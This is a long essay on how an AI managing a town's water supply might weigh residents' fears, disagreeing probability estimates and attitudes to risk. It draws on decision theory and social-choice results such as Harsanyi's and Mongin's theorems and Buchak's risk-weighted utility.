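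A year later, New York's highest court decided *Criscuola v. Power Authority*, in which the state had taken rights over private land to build a high-voltage power line. The owners said buyers would avoid the rest of their land for fear that the line caused cancer. The court held that the owners didn't have to show this fear was reasonable. If the fear lowered the land's market price, the state had to pay for the loss.

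The New York and Michigan decisions can be reconciled. When a state takes part of someone's land, it owes the owner the value she has lost, and if a buyer offers her $50,000 less, she loses that amount whether or not the buyer is mistaken. A company that never touched the land owes the owners nothing unless they show that it wronged them, and strangers' false beliefs don't show this. The water AI acts for the whole town but takes nobody's land, so its case falls between the two. A reasonable town might compensate the few homeowners next to the new source, because they bear a loss so that everyone else can save money. It could do so without conceding that the source is dangerous.

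### When nobody is afraid

In the reverse case, the residents trust water that the AI expects to kill ten of them a year. Viscusi observes that people generally assign zero probability to a danger that nobody has drawn their attention to. If so, a populist AI would value the filter at nothing. In Johansson-Stenman's model, the filter relieves no fear and saves no bottled water, but *p* × *V* is now $10,000 for each resident, so the filter is worth $100 million a year. The model counts danger that nobody fears as well as fear that has no basis, so counting fear does not mean deferring to the residents' estimate of the risk.

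Telling the trusting residents about the danger will frighten them, and that fear counts as a harm by the same accounting, but the danger is large enough to justify warning them. Suppose the filter takes a year to build, and a warning makes every resident spend $150 on bottled water and suffer fear valued at $500. The warning costs the town $6.5 million and prevents deaths valued at up to $100 million.

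The AI should tell the residents about even a small danger, say how small it is, and accept that some of them will overreact. The calculation can favour keeping quiet: if the real risk were 1 in a million, the expected deaths would cost $100,000 a year, and a warning that set off the same spending and fear would do 65 times as much harm as the water. But Nadine Montgomery's obstetrician also kept quiet about a risk because of how she expected patients to react, and the court rejected that reason.

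Mistaken fear can save lives. Viscusi reports that Americans estimate a smoker's chance of lung cancer at 42 in 100, which is four to eight times too high, and that smoking rates would have been roughly 8% higher if people had known the true risk. An AI designed only to minimize deaths would not correct this mistake. Viscusi thinks warnings should help people make informed choices rather than frighten them into as much caution as possible. On that view, the AI should correct the figure even though some people will smoke more.

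A related idea is to make a danger easier to notice. *Beneficial safety decreases* (Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz, 2010) models people whose biased judgement leads them to take larger risks than they intend, and argues that a regulator can sometimes make them better off by changing their surroundings to seem less safe. In the trusting town, the AI might add a harmless dye to the unfiltered water so that people remember to boil it. This doesn't have to involve deception, even though it resembles the empty box in reverse. Gas companies add a strong smell to nearly odourless natural gas so that people notice leaks. The smell works even when everyone knows why it is there, whereas the empty box stops working as soon as people know what is inside.

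## What if the affected people disagree with one another?

So far we have assumed that all the residents of a town share one estimate of the risk. In a real town, some would trust the water, some would fear it, and many would have no idea whether it was safe. An AI acting on "the residents' estimate" therefore has to decide what counts as that estimate.

One possible rule is that the AI should choose one option over another if every resident prefers it, each going by their own estimates. Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle ("ex ante" means before the outcome is known). The principle causes serious trouble when people hold different beliefs, even though it is hard to object to a choice that everyone affected wants.

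### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed how much follows from the principle if everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose each person ranks options by expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose an AI acting for these people also ranks options by expected utility, with the same probabilities, and obeys the Pareto principle. Then the AI's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

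W(x) = *a*₁*u*₁(x) + *a*₂*u*₂(x) + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ(x)

Here *u*₁(x) is the value of outcome x to the first person and *a*₁ is the weight that person gets. Because everyone uses the same probabilities, the same weights apply to expected values, so E[W] = *a*₁E[*u*₁] + … + *a*ₙE[*u*ₙ]. An AI that chooses consistently under risk and never overrules a preference that everyone shares must therefore act as if it were adding up people's weighted gains and losses.

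The theorem doesn't specify the weights. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) discusses one way to set them, by rescaling each person's utilities so that their worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1, and then weighting everyone equally.

### Why different beliefs break it

Forty years later, Philippe Mongin showed that the result does not hold if people assign different probabilities. As Brandl summarises it, an AI that obeys the Pareto principle and maximises expected utility must then copy one person's preferences, unless everyone has the same utility function.

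An example with two people and two possible states of the world shows why. Ann gives state A a 90% chance and Bob gives it 10%. Suppose the AI adds up their expected utilities, each calculated with that person's own probabilities. Ann's welfare in state A then gets a weight of 0.9, and Bob's gets 0.1. In state B the weights are reversed. The AI thus treats Ann's welfare as nine times as important as Bob's in state A and a ninth as important in state B. But Harsanyi's formula uses the same weights in every state. The ratio can stay constant only if the AI gives Ann or Bob no weight at all.

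Even small disagreements are enough to force the AI to ignore somebody. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2025) considers people who entertain many probabilities and find some more plausible than others. Even then, the AI has to ignore somebody unless everyone finds the same set of probabilities most plausible, which will hardly ever happen in a town of 10,000 people.

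### An agreement built on disagreement

Mongin thought the Pareto principle was at fault. Suppose Ann lives in the east of a town and Bob in the west, and the AI could reopen an old well that would save them both money. Pumping would stir up contamination, which the groundwater would carry either east or west. The person whose side is contaminated would lose 20 units of welfare, and the other would gain 10. Each is 90% sure that the contamination would flow toward the other.

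| | Flows west | Flows east | What each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +10 | −20 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = +7 |
| Bob | −20 | +10 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = +7 |
| Total | −10 | −10 | |

Both want the well, so the Pareto principle tells the AI to open it. Yet they will lose 10 between them whatever happens.

People sometimes agree only because their conflicting beliefs and conflicting interests cancel out, which Mongin called spurious unanimity. Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, retell his example of islanders and mainlanders who both want a bridge. The islanders want and expect traffic to flow mainly towards the mainland, while the mainlanders want and expect it to flow mainly towards the island. In a starker case, two men may agree to a duel because each expects to survive.

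If Ann and Bob came to agree on the probability *p* that the contamination flows west, they would no longer both want the well. Ann's expected gain from it would be 30*p* − 20, so she would want it only if *p* were above two thirds. Bob's would be 10 − 30*p*, so he would want it only if *p* were below one third.

The AI should tell Ann and Bob what the other believes and why, and should not open the well just because they both agree to it. There are reasons to honour their agreement. Both are adults, nobody has pressed them, people may generally bet with one another, and refusing would overrule the only two people affected. But each of them accepts the plan because they expect the other to be harmed. The AI doesn't know which of them will be, but it knows that one will, and it would be the one to turn on the pump. If it did this in 5,000 towns, each with an Ann and a Bob, it would be choosing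 to harm 5,000 people.

The AI can still trust some agreements between people with different beliefs. One check is to have each person judge the plan using the other's probabilities. Ann would expect 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −17 using Bob's, so she would no longer support the plan. But suppose half the town puts the yearly risk of death from the water at 1 in 1,000 and the other half puts it at 1 in 5,000. At $10 million per death prevented, a filter that costs each resident $100 a year is worth $10,000 by the first estimate and $2,000 by the second. Everyone would want the filter under either estimate, so the AI has no reason to doubt their agreement.

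### Counting only shared beliefs

In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed applying the Pareto principle only to choices where people agree on all the relevant probabilities. If everyone thinks a pump has a 1 in 50 chance of failing, and two options differ only in what happens when it fails, the AI would have to respect a unanimous preference between them. It would not have to respect Ann and Bob's agreement, which depends on which way the water flows, because they disagree about how likely each direction is.

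This weaker principle again leads to Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities. More surprisingly, it also requires the AI's probabilities to be a weighted average of the people's. With equal weights, the AI would give each direction a 50% chance and reject the well, because at those odds Ann and Bob would each lose 5 on average. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) also derives a combination of individual beliefs from a restricted principle of individual sovereignty.

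These theorems give the AI a reason to prefer the plain average to other formulas, but they leave the weights open. The choice of weights can determine whether the average reaches a safety limit. Suppose 9,000 residents put the risk from the water at 1 in 10 million and 1,000 put it at 1 in 1,000. With equal weights, the 1,000 higher estimates raise the average to about 1 in 10,000, which is HSE's limit for the public.

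Brandl derives equal weights from further conditions, including that the rule treat everyone alike. Equal treatment is attractive for people's interests but much less so for their estimates. A toxicologist's welfare matters no more than a neighbour's, but her opinion about solvents should count for more. Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, object to this whole approach on similar grounds. They see no reason why one theorem should settle both what to believe, which is a question about evidence, and how to weigh people's welfare, which is a question of ethics.

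Plain averaging also gives different results depending on whether the AI averages before or after taking new evidence into account. Suppose a test gives a result that is twice as likely if the contamination flows west. If the AI averages Ann's and Bob's estimates first and then updates, the chance of a westward flow rises from 50% to 67%. If Ann and Bob update first and the AI then averages, it gets 56%. Pivato and Tchouante report that the economist Franz Dietrich avoided this problem with a theorem that leads to geometric averages instead. For the divided town, a geometric average with equal weights gives about 1 in 4 million, well inside what HSE considers broadly acceptable. Dietrich's theorem and the theorem supporting plain averaging therefore lead to opposite decisions about the filter.

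### When each person knows half

Even a belief that everyone shares can be badly wrong if people have different information. Mongin and Pivato imagine a card drawn from a pack with one joker. One person privately learns that the card isn't from a black suit, and another learns that it isn't from a red one. Together, these facts show that the card is the joker, but each person knows only one of them and thinks there is about a 4% chance that it is the joker, so both would rather bet on an ordinary card. Because they agree on both the probability and the bet, under the restricted Pareto principle the AI should follow them.

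Mongin and Pivato call this complementary ignorance, and it could easily happen in the water town. Suppose the water is dangerous if and only if a tannery buried waste in a certain field and the new pump draws from under that field. An old resident knows about the waste but thinks there is a 4% chance that the pump reaches it. An engineer knows that the pump draws from under the field but thinks there is a 4% chance that waste is buried there. Both put the danger at 4%, so any average of their estimates is also 4%, although together they know enough to be certain that the water is dangerous.

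A defender of averaging could say that the AI should infer from people's estimates what each person has learned. Mongin and Pivato reply that an AI able to do this would find the answer without averaging. They conclude that a collective belief should depend on where people's beliefs came from as well as on the beliefs themselves. An AI that talks to every household is unusually well placed to ask where residents' beliefs came from, and it would miss the most useful part of what they know if it asked only for their estimates.

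### The planner's own probabilities

Mongin and Pivato's alternative divides uncertainty into two kinds. Where everyone agrees on the probabilities, the planner respects unanimous preferences. Where people disagree, the planner forms its own probabilities, which need not depend on theirs, but still adds up people's own utilities. The AI would therefore accept the town's agreed figure for pump failures, consult a hydrologist about the groundwater, and let Ann and Bob judge how bad falling ill would be.

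This avoids spurious unanimity, since no estimate of the flow makes the well worth opening. It doesn't fully solve complementary ignorance, as Mongin and Pivato admit, but at least it doesn't force the AI to accept a wrong answer. It also fits the medical division of labour between facts and aims.

The drawback is that the AI will sometimes overrule everybody. *Inequality and Uncertainty* (Adler and Sanchirico, 2006) shows that a planner who cares about equality may have to do this even when everyone agrees on all the probabilities. If the AI is wrong about the groundwater, nothing in the method corrects it. The proposal is therefore only as good as the AI's estimates, and nobody can fully check those estimates for rare dangers.

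### A test that takes no side

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, propose a test for a planner who knows that somebody is wrong but can't tell who. They begin with a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson over what was inside a pillow. Stiglitz thought there was a 90% chance that it was natural down, and Wilson thought there was a 10% chance. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would pay $50 to replace the pillow, which they had to cut open to settle the bet. Each expected to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35, even though together they were certain to lose $50.

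The belief-neutral test rejects a plan only if the plan fails under every belief held by anyone involved and under every mixture of those beliefs. Under any belief, the pillow bet loses $50 and Ann and Bob's well loses 10, so the test rejects both without anyone having to find out who is right.

These verdicts depend on counting everyone's gains equally. If Stiglitz's dollars mattered far more than Wilson's, the bet would look good by Stiglitz's belief. Brunnermeier and colleagues therefore offer a second version, in which we ask whether some other arrangement would be better for everyone. By Stiglitz's belief, the bet moves an average of $80 from Wilson to him. If Wilson handed over $80 instead, both would be better off, because they would still have the pillow. This version is harder to apply to the well because Bob can't give Ann his health, though money might be a substitute.

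The test is useful when people each think that accidents happen to others. Brunnermeier and colleagues give the example of motorists who know the average accident rate but think their own risk is lower, and so don't wear seat belts. Suppose all 10,000 residents accept that the unfiltered water will kill ten people a year, but each puts their own risk at 1 in 10 million. At $10 million per death, a filter that costs each resident $100 a year is worth only $1 a year to them, so they unanimously reject it. Yet the expected number of deaths is ten a year under every resident's beliefs, and therefore under every mixture of those beliefs. The unfiltered source fails the test because it saves $1 million a year in filters but loses $100 million in lives.

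The test is much less useful when people disagree about the total danger. Brunnermeier and colleagues change their example so that Wilson thinks the pillow is probably poisonous, and destroying a poisonous pillow is worth $100 to society. The bet is now worthwhile by Wilson's belief but not by Stiglitz's, so the test is inconclusive. It is also inconclusive if residents' estimates of the water's risk range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, because the filter pays for itself only if the risk is above 1 in 100,000. The advice in such cases is not to intervene, which is of little use to an AI that has to choose a source.

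The test is good at finding plans that amount to bets, but it also can't detect a mistake that everyone shares. If all the residents think the water is harmless, every mixture of their beliefs implies that it is harmless, and the filter fails the test. Brunnermeier and colleagues allow the planner to add other reasonable beliefs to the set. If the AI added its own estimate of 1 in 1,000, the test would no longer rule out the filter, but it wouldn't support it either, because it can't determine how dangerous the water is.

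Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and Schmeidler propose a less strict rule. They would endorse a plan only if everyone prefers it by their own beliefs *and* there is some single belief by which everyone would gain. The pillow bet fails this rule, but so does a ban on the bet, because both men want to go ahead. An AI that followed the rule would be neither required to help with the bet nor permitted to stop it, which seems right for a bet over a pillow. Brunnermeier and colleagues' stricter test suits cases where the loss is serious and the planner has good evidence that the agreement comes from error. They suggest asking people why they agreed, since two people who enjoy gambling may find the bet worth the money.

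### Serving several owners

In *Servant of Many Masters*, the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2017) ask what policy a machine with several owners must follow if no other policy could be better for one owner without being worse for another, with each owner judging by their own beliefs.

In a version of their example, Ann and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour it is, but Ann is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Ann when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

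No robot with fixed weights could follow it. If Ann's share of the weight were more than two thirds, she would get every cake. If it were less than one third, Bob would, and anywhere in between the robot would always cut the cake in half. Critch and Russell prove that an efficient policy must judge each owner's interests by that owner's beliefs, and must multiply each owner's weight by the probability they gave to what the machine then observes:

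new weight = old weight × probability the owner gave to the observation

If Ann and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Ann the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, halving it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. If the owners have the same beliefs, the ratio of their weights never changes, and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

Like the pillow bet, the cake policy leaves the two people worse off in total. Half a cake each is worth 40 in total, but a whole cake for one of them is worth only 30, so Ann and Bob together lose 10 whatever the colour. The policy therefore fails the belief-neutral test, even though it is efficient by their own beliefs. Both results are correct under their own assumptions. Critch and Russell take the owners' beliefs as given and assume that they have heard each other out and still disagree, while Brunnermeier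 and colleagues assume that someone's beliefs are distorted.

There is a practical argument for letting owners make such bets. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, worries that two nations that can't agree on how a shared AI should behave might rush to build rival systems, with less time to make either one safe. If a few bets make sharing attractive enough to prevent this, they may be worth allowing despite their drawbacks.

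Betting safety is much worse than betting cake. Suppose half the residents gave contamination a 1 in 10 chance and the other half gave it 1 in 1,000. If the water turns out to be contaminated, the AI counts the worried half's interests a hundred times as much as the trusting half's. If it had clean bottled water for only half the town, it would give it all to the worried half, even if the others were far more ill. In exchange, if the water had proved clean, the trusting half's interests would have counted about 11% more than their neighbours', which was a good deal by their own estimates. The effect also compounds over time. If each month's readings are twice as likely under one group's beliefs as under the other's, that group's interests count about a thousand times as much after ten months.

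Mongin and Pivato consider whether people who predict well deserve such a reward. Perhaps they do, since they presumably prepared better, but people who predicted badly are less prepared and may need more help. It is also doubtful that anyone's share of welfare should depend on how accurate, or how lucky, their beliefs were.

It seems clear that an AI shouldn't let residents bet their place in the queue for clean drinking water. A resident who trusted the company's leaflet doesn't deserve to be poisoned for it, and her children never made a prediction. Such a deal would also be hard to keep, since Critch and Russell's approach depends on people standing by the deal after they have lost, and the half of the town left without clean water wouldn't. An AI could reasonably let residents bet part of their water bills on the test results instead.

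The formula resembles the ordinary rule for learning from evidence, but it changes how much a person matters instead of how much to trust a belief. If the worried residents turn out to be right, the AI should trust their risk estimates more next time, which it can do while protecting everyone equally.

### Cautious planners and undecided residents

*Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) models a planner who suspects that everyone's beliefs are distorted. For any beliefs she might adopt, she scores each policy pessimistically, allowing for the truth to differ somewhat from those beliefs. She then adopts the beliefs that give her best policy the highest score. In this model, they are always one individual's beliefs, even though she might be expected to hedge by mixing everyone's.

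The result shows that caution about error doesn't automatically lead to compromise, but this planner chooses her beliefs in a questionable way. In the divided water town, the most trusting resident's estimate would score highest because it makes cheap water look nearly risk-free. The only exception would be for a planner so worried about error that she would buy the filter anyway. An AI that chose its estimate by how well things would turn out if the estimate were true would be thinking wishfully, however pessimistic its later calculations were.

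Mudekereza also finds that combining beliefs becomes possible again when people's tastes differ enough and each person accepts a range of probabilities around a best guess. If those ranges meet at only one point, the planner adopts that point, which is a weighted average of the best guesses. This suggests asking residents which estimates they could accept as well as which one they favour. If some accept 1 to 3% and others accept 3 to 5%, the AI can use 3% without telling anyone their view is unreasonable.

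Many residents won't be able to say whether the new source is better or worse. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, argue that this reserved judgement is information too. They study the principle that if nobody is willing to judge one option at least as good as another, society shouldn't either.

This seemingly modest principle falls into Mongin's trap even when people have the same range of beliefs. Suppose two politicians consider a reform that gives the first +30 and the second −70 in one state of the world, and the reverse in the other. Both think the chance of the first state could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. At 80% the first politician expects to gain 10 from the reform, and at 20% the second does. So neither can say that keeping things as they are is at least as good as the reform. Under the principle, society can't say so either,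 even though the reform loses 40 in total in both states.

Kurata and Nakamura therefore limit the principle to choices where people want the same outcomes. Society must then consider every combination of beliefs that its members find plausible. Suppose a reform would give everyone +30 in one state and −70 in the other. It is worthwhile only if the first state has at least a 70% chance. One person thinks the chance is between 60% and 80%, and another thinks it is between 20% and 30%, so neither would endorse the reform. A planner who adopted 80%, which the first person finds plausible, would endorse it anyway. The new principle rules this out by requiring the planner to also consider some probability between 30% and 60%.

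The water AI could make the same mistake. If residents say the risk might be 1 in 10 million or 1 in 10,000, the AI can't pick the lower figure and report that it acted on their estimate. The residents have said they don't know whether the water is safe, which is different from agreeing to drink it.

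## Is it a mistaken estimate or a different attitude to risk?

A resident who refuses the cheap water may estimate the risk just as the AI does but be more cautious. The AI then has no false belief to correct, and it has to decide whether to act on her caution.

### Two people who refuse the same bet

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, by Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán, gives the example of a bet on a fair coin. Heads wins 10 and tails loses 1, measured in utility. The standard theory of rational choice ranks options by expected utility, the same sum of probability-weighted values that Harsanyi used:

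EU = *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*u*ₙ

The bet has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5, so it is better than a sure 3 according to the theory. A cautious person might still take the 3.

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that either choice can be rational. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, separates how much a person values the outcomes, how likely she thinks they are, and how much weight she gives to gains that she has only some chance of getting. A risk function, *r*, describes the last of these. The person starts from the worst outcome, which she is sure to get at least, and adds the possible improvement, weighted by *r* of its probability *p*:

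REU = *u*(worse) + *r*(*p*) × [*u*(better) − *u*(worse)]

If there are more than two outcomes, Buchak adds a term like this for each step up. When *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. One of her cautious characters has *r*(*p*) = *p*², which gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.25. This person values the coin bet at −1 + 0.25 × 11 = 1.75, so they take the sure 3.

Now imagine someone who isn't cautious at all but wrongly thinks heads has a 25% chance. The bet's expected utility by that estimate is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−1), which is also 1.75, so this person takes the sure 3 too.

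Both people give a weight of 0.25 to the extra value of the heads prize over the tails prize, so they put the same value on any bet that pays more on heads, whatever the prizes are. An AI could watch them make a thousand choices among such bets without learning which of them was cautious and which was wrong about the coin.

The AI needs to know whether a person is mistaken or cautious, because a mistaken person may want the bet after learning that the coin is fair, while a cautious person already knows it is fair and still doesn't want the bet. An AI that adopted the mistaken person's 25% estimate and also assumed caution would do even worse. It would give heads a weight of 0.0625 and value the bet at about −0.31, so it would refuse the bet even when the alternative was to get nothing.

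### Telling caution from error

Bets on tails can separate the two people. If tails wins 10 and heads loses 1, the cautious person still values the bet at 1.75, but the mistaken person now expects 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 1 = 7.25. This test doesn't identify a mistaken person who expects to lose whichever side they pick. It also can't be used for a risk like the water, because nobody can swap the outcomes as the bet swaps heads and tails.

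A more general test compares the uncertain risk with one whose odds everyone knows. The AI could offer a person a choice between two bets that each pay 10 for a win and lose 1 otherwise. The first wins if the coin lands heads, and the second wins if a ball drawn from a bag of 100 is red. Because the payoffs are the same, even a very cautious person should prefer the bet she thinks is more likely to win. If she is indifferent when 50 balls are red, she thinks the coin is fair, whereas if she is indifferent at 25, she thinks heads has a 25% chance. The AI can then measure her caution by having her choose between sure amounts and a draw from the bag.

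The AI could ask a resident whether she would rather drink the water for a year or take a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. If she puts the water's risk at 1 in 10 million, she should choose the water, however cautious she is. Her answer may also reflect dread or her lack of control over the supply, so the AI should ask for her estimate directly and see how she responds to evidence. Seeing about 500 heads in a thousand flips should change the mistaken person's mind about the bet, but not the cautious person's.

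Choices about money can also reflect how much each extra pound is worth to someone. Thoma points out that a person may prefer a sure £100 to a 50% chance of £300 because the first £100 is worth more to them than the next £200. They needn't be cautious about risk or wrong about the odds.

For tiny risks, the size of a disagreement can help show whether it comes from a mistaken estimate or a different attitude to risk. Someone with *r*(*p*) = *p*² gives a 1 in 10 million chance of death about twice its normal weight, because squaring the 99.99999% chance of survival gives about 99.99998%. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports Buchak's rough limit for reasonable caution, which is to care five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half, so *r*(0.5) = 1/6. If the function is still a power of *p*, the power is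 about 2.6, and a small chance of death gets about 2.6 times its normal weight.

Caution of this kind can't lead someone to treat a risk of 1 in 10 million as if it were 1 in 1,000. A resident who refuses the water as if the risk were ten thousand times higher probably has a different estimate, or an objection that isn't about probability. A differently shaped risk function could explain her refusal if it gave great weight to any departure from complete safety, but then she would also avoid almost all everyday risks, such as crossing a road.

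Caution matters more when a decision is close. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, the $100 filter is worth exactly what it costs, but doubling the weight of the risk makes it worth $200. But if the $10 million value per death prevented came from asking cautious people what they would pay for safety, it already includes their caution, and the AI shouldn't add it again.

### Is caution a mistake too?

If caution were just another error, the AI could correct it along with the false beliefs. Defenders of expected utility argue that it follows from basic axioms of rational choice and brings better results in the long run. The best-known evidence that people don't follow it is the Allais paradox, which involves two choices about a lottery with 100 tickets:

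| Choice | Option most people take | Option most people refuse |
|---|---|---|
| First | $1 million for certain | 89 tickets pay $1 million, 10 pay $5 million, 1 pays nothing |
| Second | 10 tickets pay $5 million, 90 pay nothing | 11 tickets pay $1 million, 89 pay nothing |

If getting nothing is worth 0, the first choice implies that an 11% chance of $1 million is worth more than a 10% chance of $5 million. The second implies the opposite, so no assignment of expected utilities explains both. Buchak's theory can explain them if, for example, *r*(*p*) = *p*², $1 million is worth 1 and $5 million is worth 2. The gamble refused in the first choice is then worth 0.99² + 0.1² ≈ 0.99, just less than the certain million. In the second choice, the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, and the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.11² ≈ 0.012.

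This doesn't prove that the choices are rational, since most people could be making the same mistake. But the odds are printed on the page, so any mistake isn't about probability, and learning more about the tickets wouldn't correct it. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite lottery experiments with stated odds in which 56–81% of participants were risk-averse, so an AI that treated all caution as error would overrule most of the people it served.

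Buchak thinks some caution is unreasonable. A person who never drives because an accident is possible is consistent but gives too little weight to everything that could go well. Buchak admits that there is no precise line between reasonable and unreasonable attitudes to risk, so somebody would have to draw one for the AI.

### One rescue or a hundred

How cautious an AI should be also depends on whom it acts for. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem and gives the example of an automated rescue centre. The centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average. Thoma argues that a human coordinator could reasonably choose the first, even if every life counts equally. If so, a machine that stands in for the coordinator should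 be able to choose it too.

The machine's designer faces a different decision, because the same program will handle many emergencies. Over 100 emergencies, always choosing the risky rescue saves 150 people on average, compared with 100 for the certain one, and the chance that it saves fewer than 100 is below 0.5%. In another of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. A driver might stay in the lane to rule out killing two people. But over 100,000 such incidents, staying would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200.

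Thoma concludes that a machine designed from the standpoint of its maker or a regulator should be risk-neutral in each case, while one that stands in for an individual should sometimes be cautious. Machines that copy individual caution will almost certainly let more people die in total, but risk-neutral machines give companies and governments control over choices that individuals used to make, and leave users with decisions they would have rejected.

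The argument for risk neutrality depends on the emergencies being independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI's method has a flaw that makes every risky rescue fail, and that the rescues otherwise succeed often enough to keep the average number of people saved at 150. The designer then has at least a 10% chance of saving nobody, however many emergencies there are. If all 100 risky rescues succeed or fail together, the designer must choose between saving 100 people for certain and a 50% chance of saving 300. This is the coordinator's choice on a larger scale, so if caution was reasonable for one rescue, it seems reasonable for a hundred.

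An AI that manages water for 5,000 towns faces both independent and shared risks. Burst pipes happen more or less independently across towns, so the AI's makers have good reason to be risk-neutral about them. That reason doesn't apply to an error in the AI's model, which would affect all the towns.

Thoma also sets aside the question of who bears the risks. Suppose everyone is equally likely to be any of the four victims. The certain rescue gives each person a 25% chance of survival, and the risky one gives 37.5%. Even the most cautious person should prefer the risky rescue, because her only possible outcomes are life and death, and Buchak's kind of caution never favours a smaller chance of the better outcome. The coordinator's caution is about the total number of survivors and doesn't reflect the victims' own caution.

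Now suppose that the certain rescues are always in a fishing village and the risky ones are always on a motorway. A risk-neutral machine would never help the village. After 100 emergencies, 100 villagers whom it could have saved would be dead, and the survival of 150 motorists is no compensation to them. Repetition makes the average more reliable, but it also means that the villagers go without help because of a policy rather than bad luck. Unlike any single coordinator, the designer can at least share the rescues between the two places.

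Caution about totals can also conflict with respect for each person's caution in less tragic cases. Mogensen uses the Allais lotteries to construct two plans for a pair of equally cautious people. Whichever ticket is drawn, both plans pay the same two sums and differ only in who gets which, so someone who looks only at the outcomes should be indifferent between them. Yet both people prefer the same plan, because it gives each of them the lottery they like better. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel argues that extending Buchak's approach to groups can even lead to choices that everyone affected would reject. The instruction "Be as cautious as the residents" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the caution applies to each resident's prospects or to the town's total.

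### A proxy or a tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models of how an AI can relate to its user. A proxy represents its user and copies the user's risk attitude. If Kate prefers a guaranteed table at a mediocre restaurant to a 50% chance of one at a much better restaurant, her proxy should book the mediocre one. A tool has a risk attitude that its developer sets or limits to get good results. Users might choose from a menu of risk attitudes, as savers choose between conservative, moderate and aggressive portfolios.

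The choice between the models depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a financial adviser secretly gambles with a cautious client's pension and wins. If the client was cautious only to make sure of having enough money, the client has lost nothing. If the client also cared about not gambling, the adviser has taken something away despite the profit. The proxy model fits the second kind of client better.

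Even a faithful proxy has to decide which of its user's attitudes to copy. Many people would refuse a single bet that wins $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails, but accept 100 of them, which gain $12,500 on average and have only about a 7% chance of losing money overall. An assistant that makes hundreds of small decisions for one person may best respect her caution by being risk-neutral about each. Thoma's aggregation argument works well here because the same person gets both the gains and the losses.

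### People who aren't the user

Both models centre on the user, who is often not the one in danger. The water AI's user is the company that runs the water supply. A proxy would copy the company's attitude to risk, and a tool would have its developer's. Neither would reflect the residents' attitude.

Clatterbuck and colleagues recognise duties to third parties. They imagine a car that drives 30 mph over the speed limit because its owner hates being late, and they would limit how reckless an AI can be on its user's behalf. Such limits exclude the worst cases but leave open whose attitude to risk should guide the AI within those limits.

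Using the pedestrian's attitude to risk often changes little. A pedestrian who gains nothing from the drive faces only a higher or lower chance of being hit, and bold and timid people alike prefer the lower one. Her protection depends almost entirely on whether the car has the probability right. The residents' attitude matters more if the cheap water reduces their bills, because they are then trading safety for money, and how cautious they are affects how much money is enough.

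Stockholm University's *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights* describes a project that would give risk attitudes a larger role. Its working hypothesis is that the strength of a person's right against a risk depends on their own attitude to risk, because that attitude is evidence of how much they value what the right protects. A timid resident's objection would therefore count for more than it does under existing theories. But the hypothesis also implies that strangers may endanger a mountaineer more freely than they may endanger her cautious neighbour, even though she agreed only to the risks of climbing.

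When nobody knows the affected person's attitude to risk, Buchak says we should choose as if they had the most cautious reasonable one. In Buchak's example, a carpool driver discovers that the seatbelts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them without seatbelts, but not to fix the seatbelts and arrive late. If the most cautious reasonable attitude is roughly *r*(0.5) = 1/6, the coin bet is worth −1 + 11/6 ≈ 0.83.

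Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this principle treats exposing someone to a loss as worse than denying them a gain, which already assumes considerable caution. An overcautious adviser can deprive a client of a comfortable retirement. The objection is strong when the AI acts for a client, but weak for a pedestrian, who has no gain to miss. The principle is hard to apply to the water town if the money for filters would otherwise pay for a clinic, since both options then expose somebody to a loss.

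### Facts from the evidence, caution from the people

A natural compromise is to take the probabilities from the best evidence and the risk attitudes from the people affected. In the coin example, the AI would use a probability of 50% for everyone. It would then take the bet for the person who was wrong about the coin and the sure 3 for the cautious person, although both had made the same choice themselves.

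The main argument for this split is that evidence can show a belief about a coin is false but can't show that someone should be bolder. The split also matches the division of labour in medicine and stops a developer from presenting its own appetite for risk as expertise.

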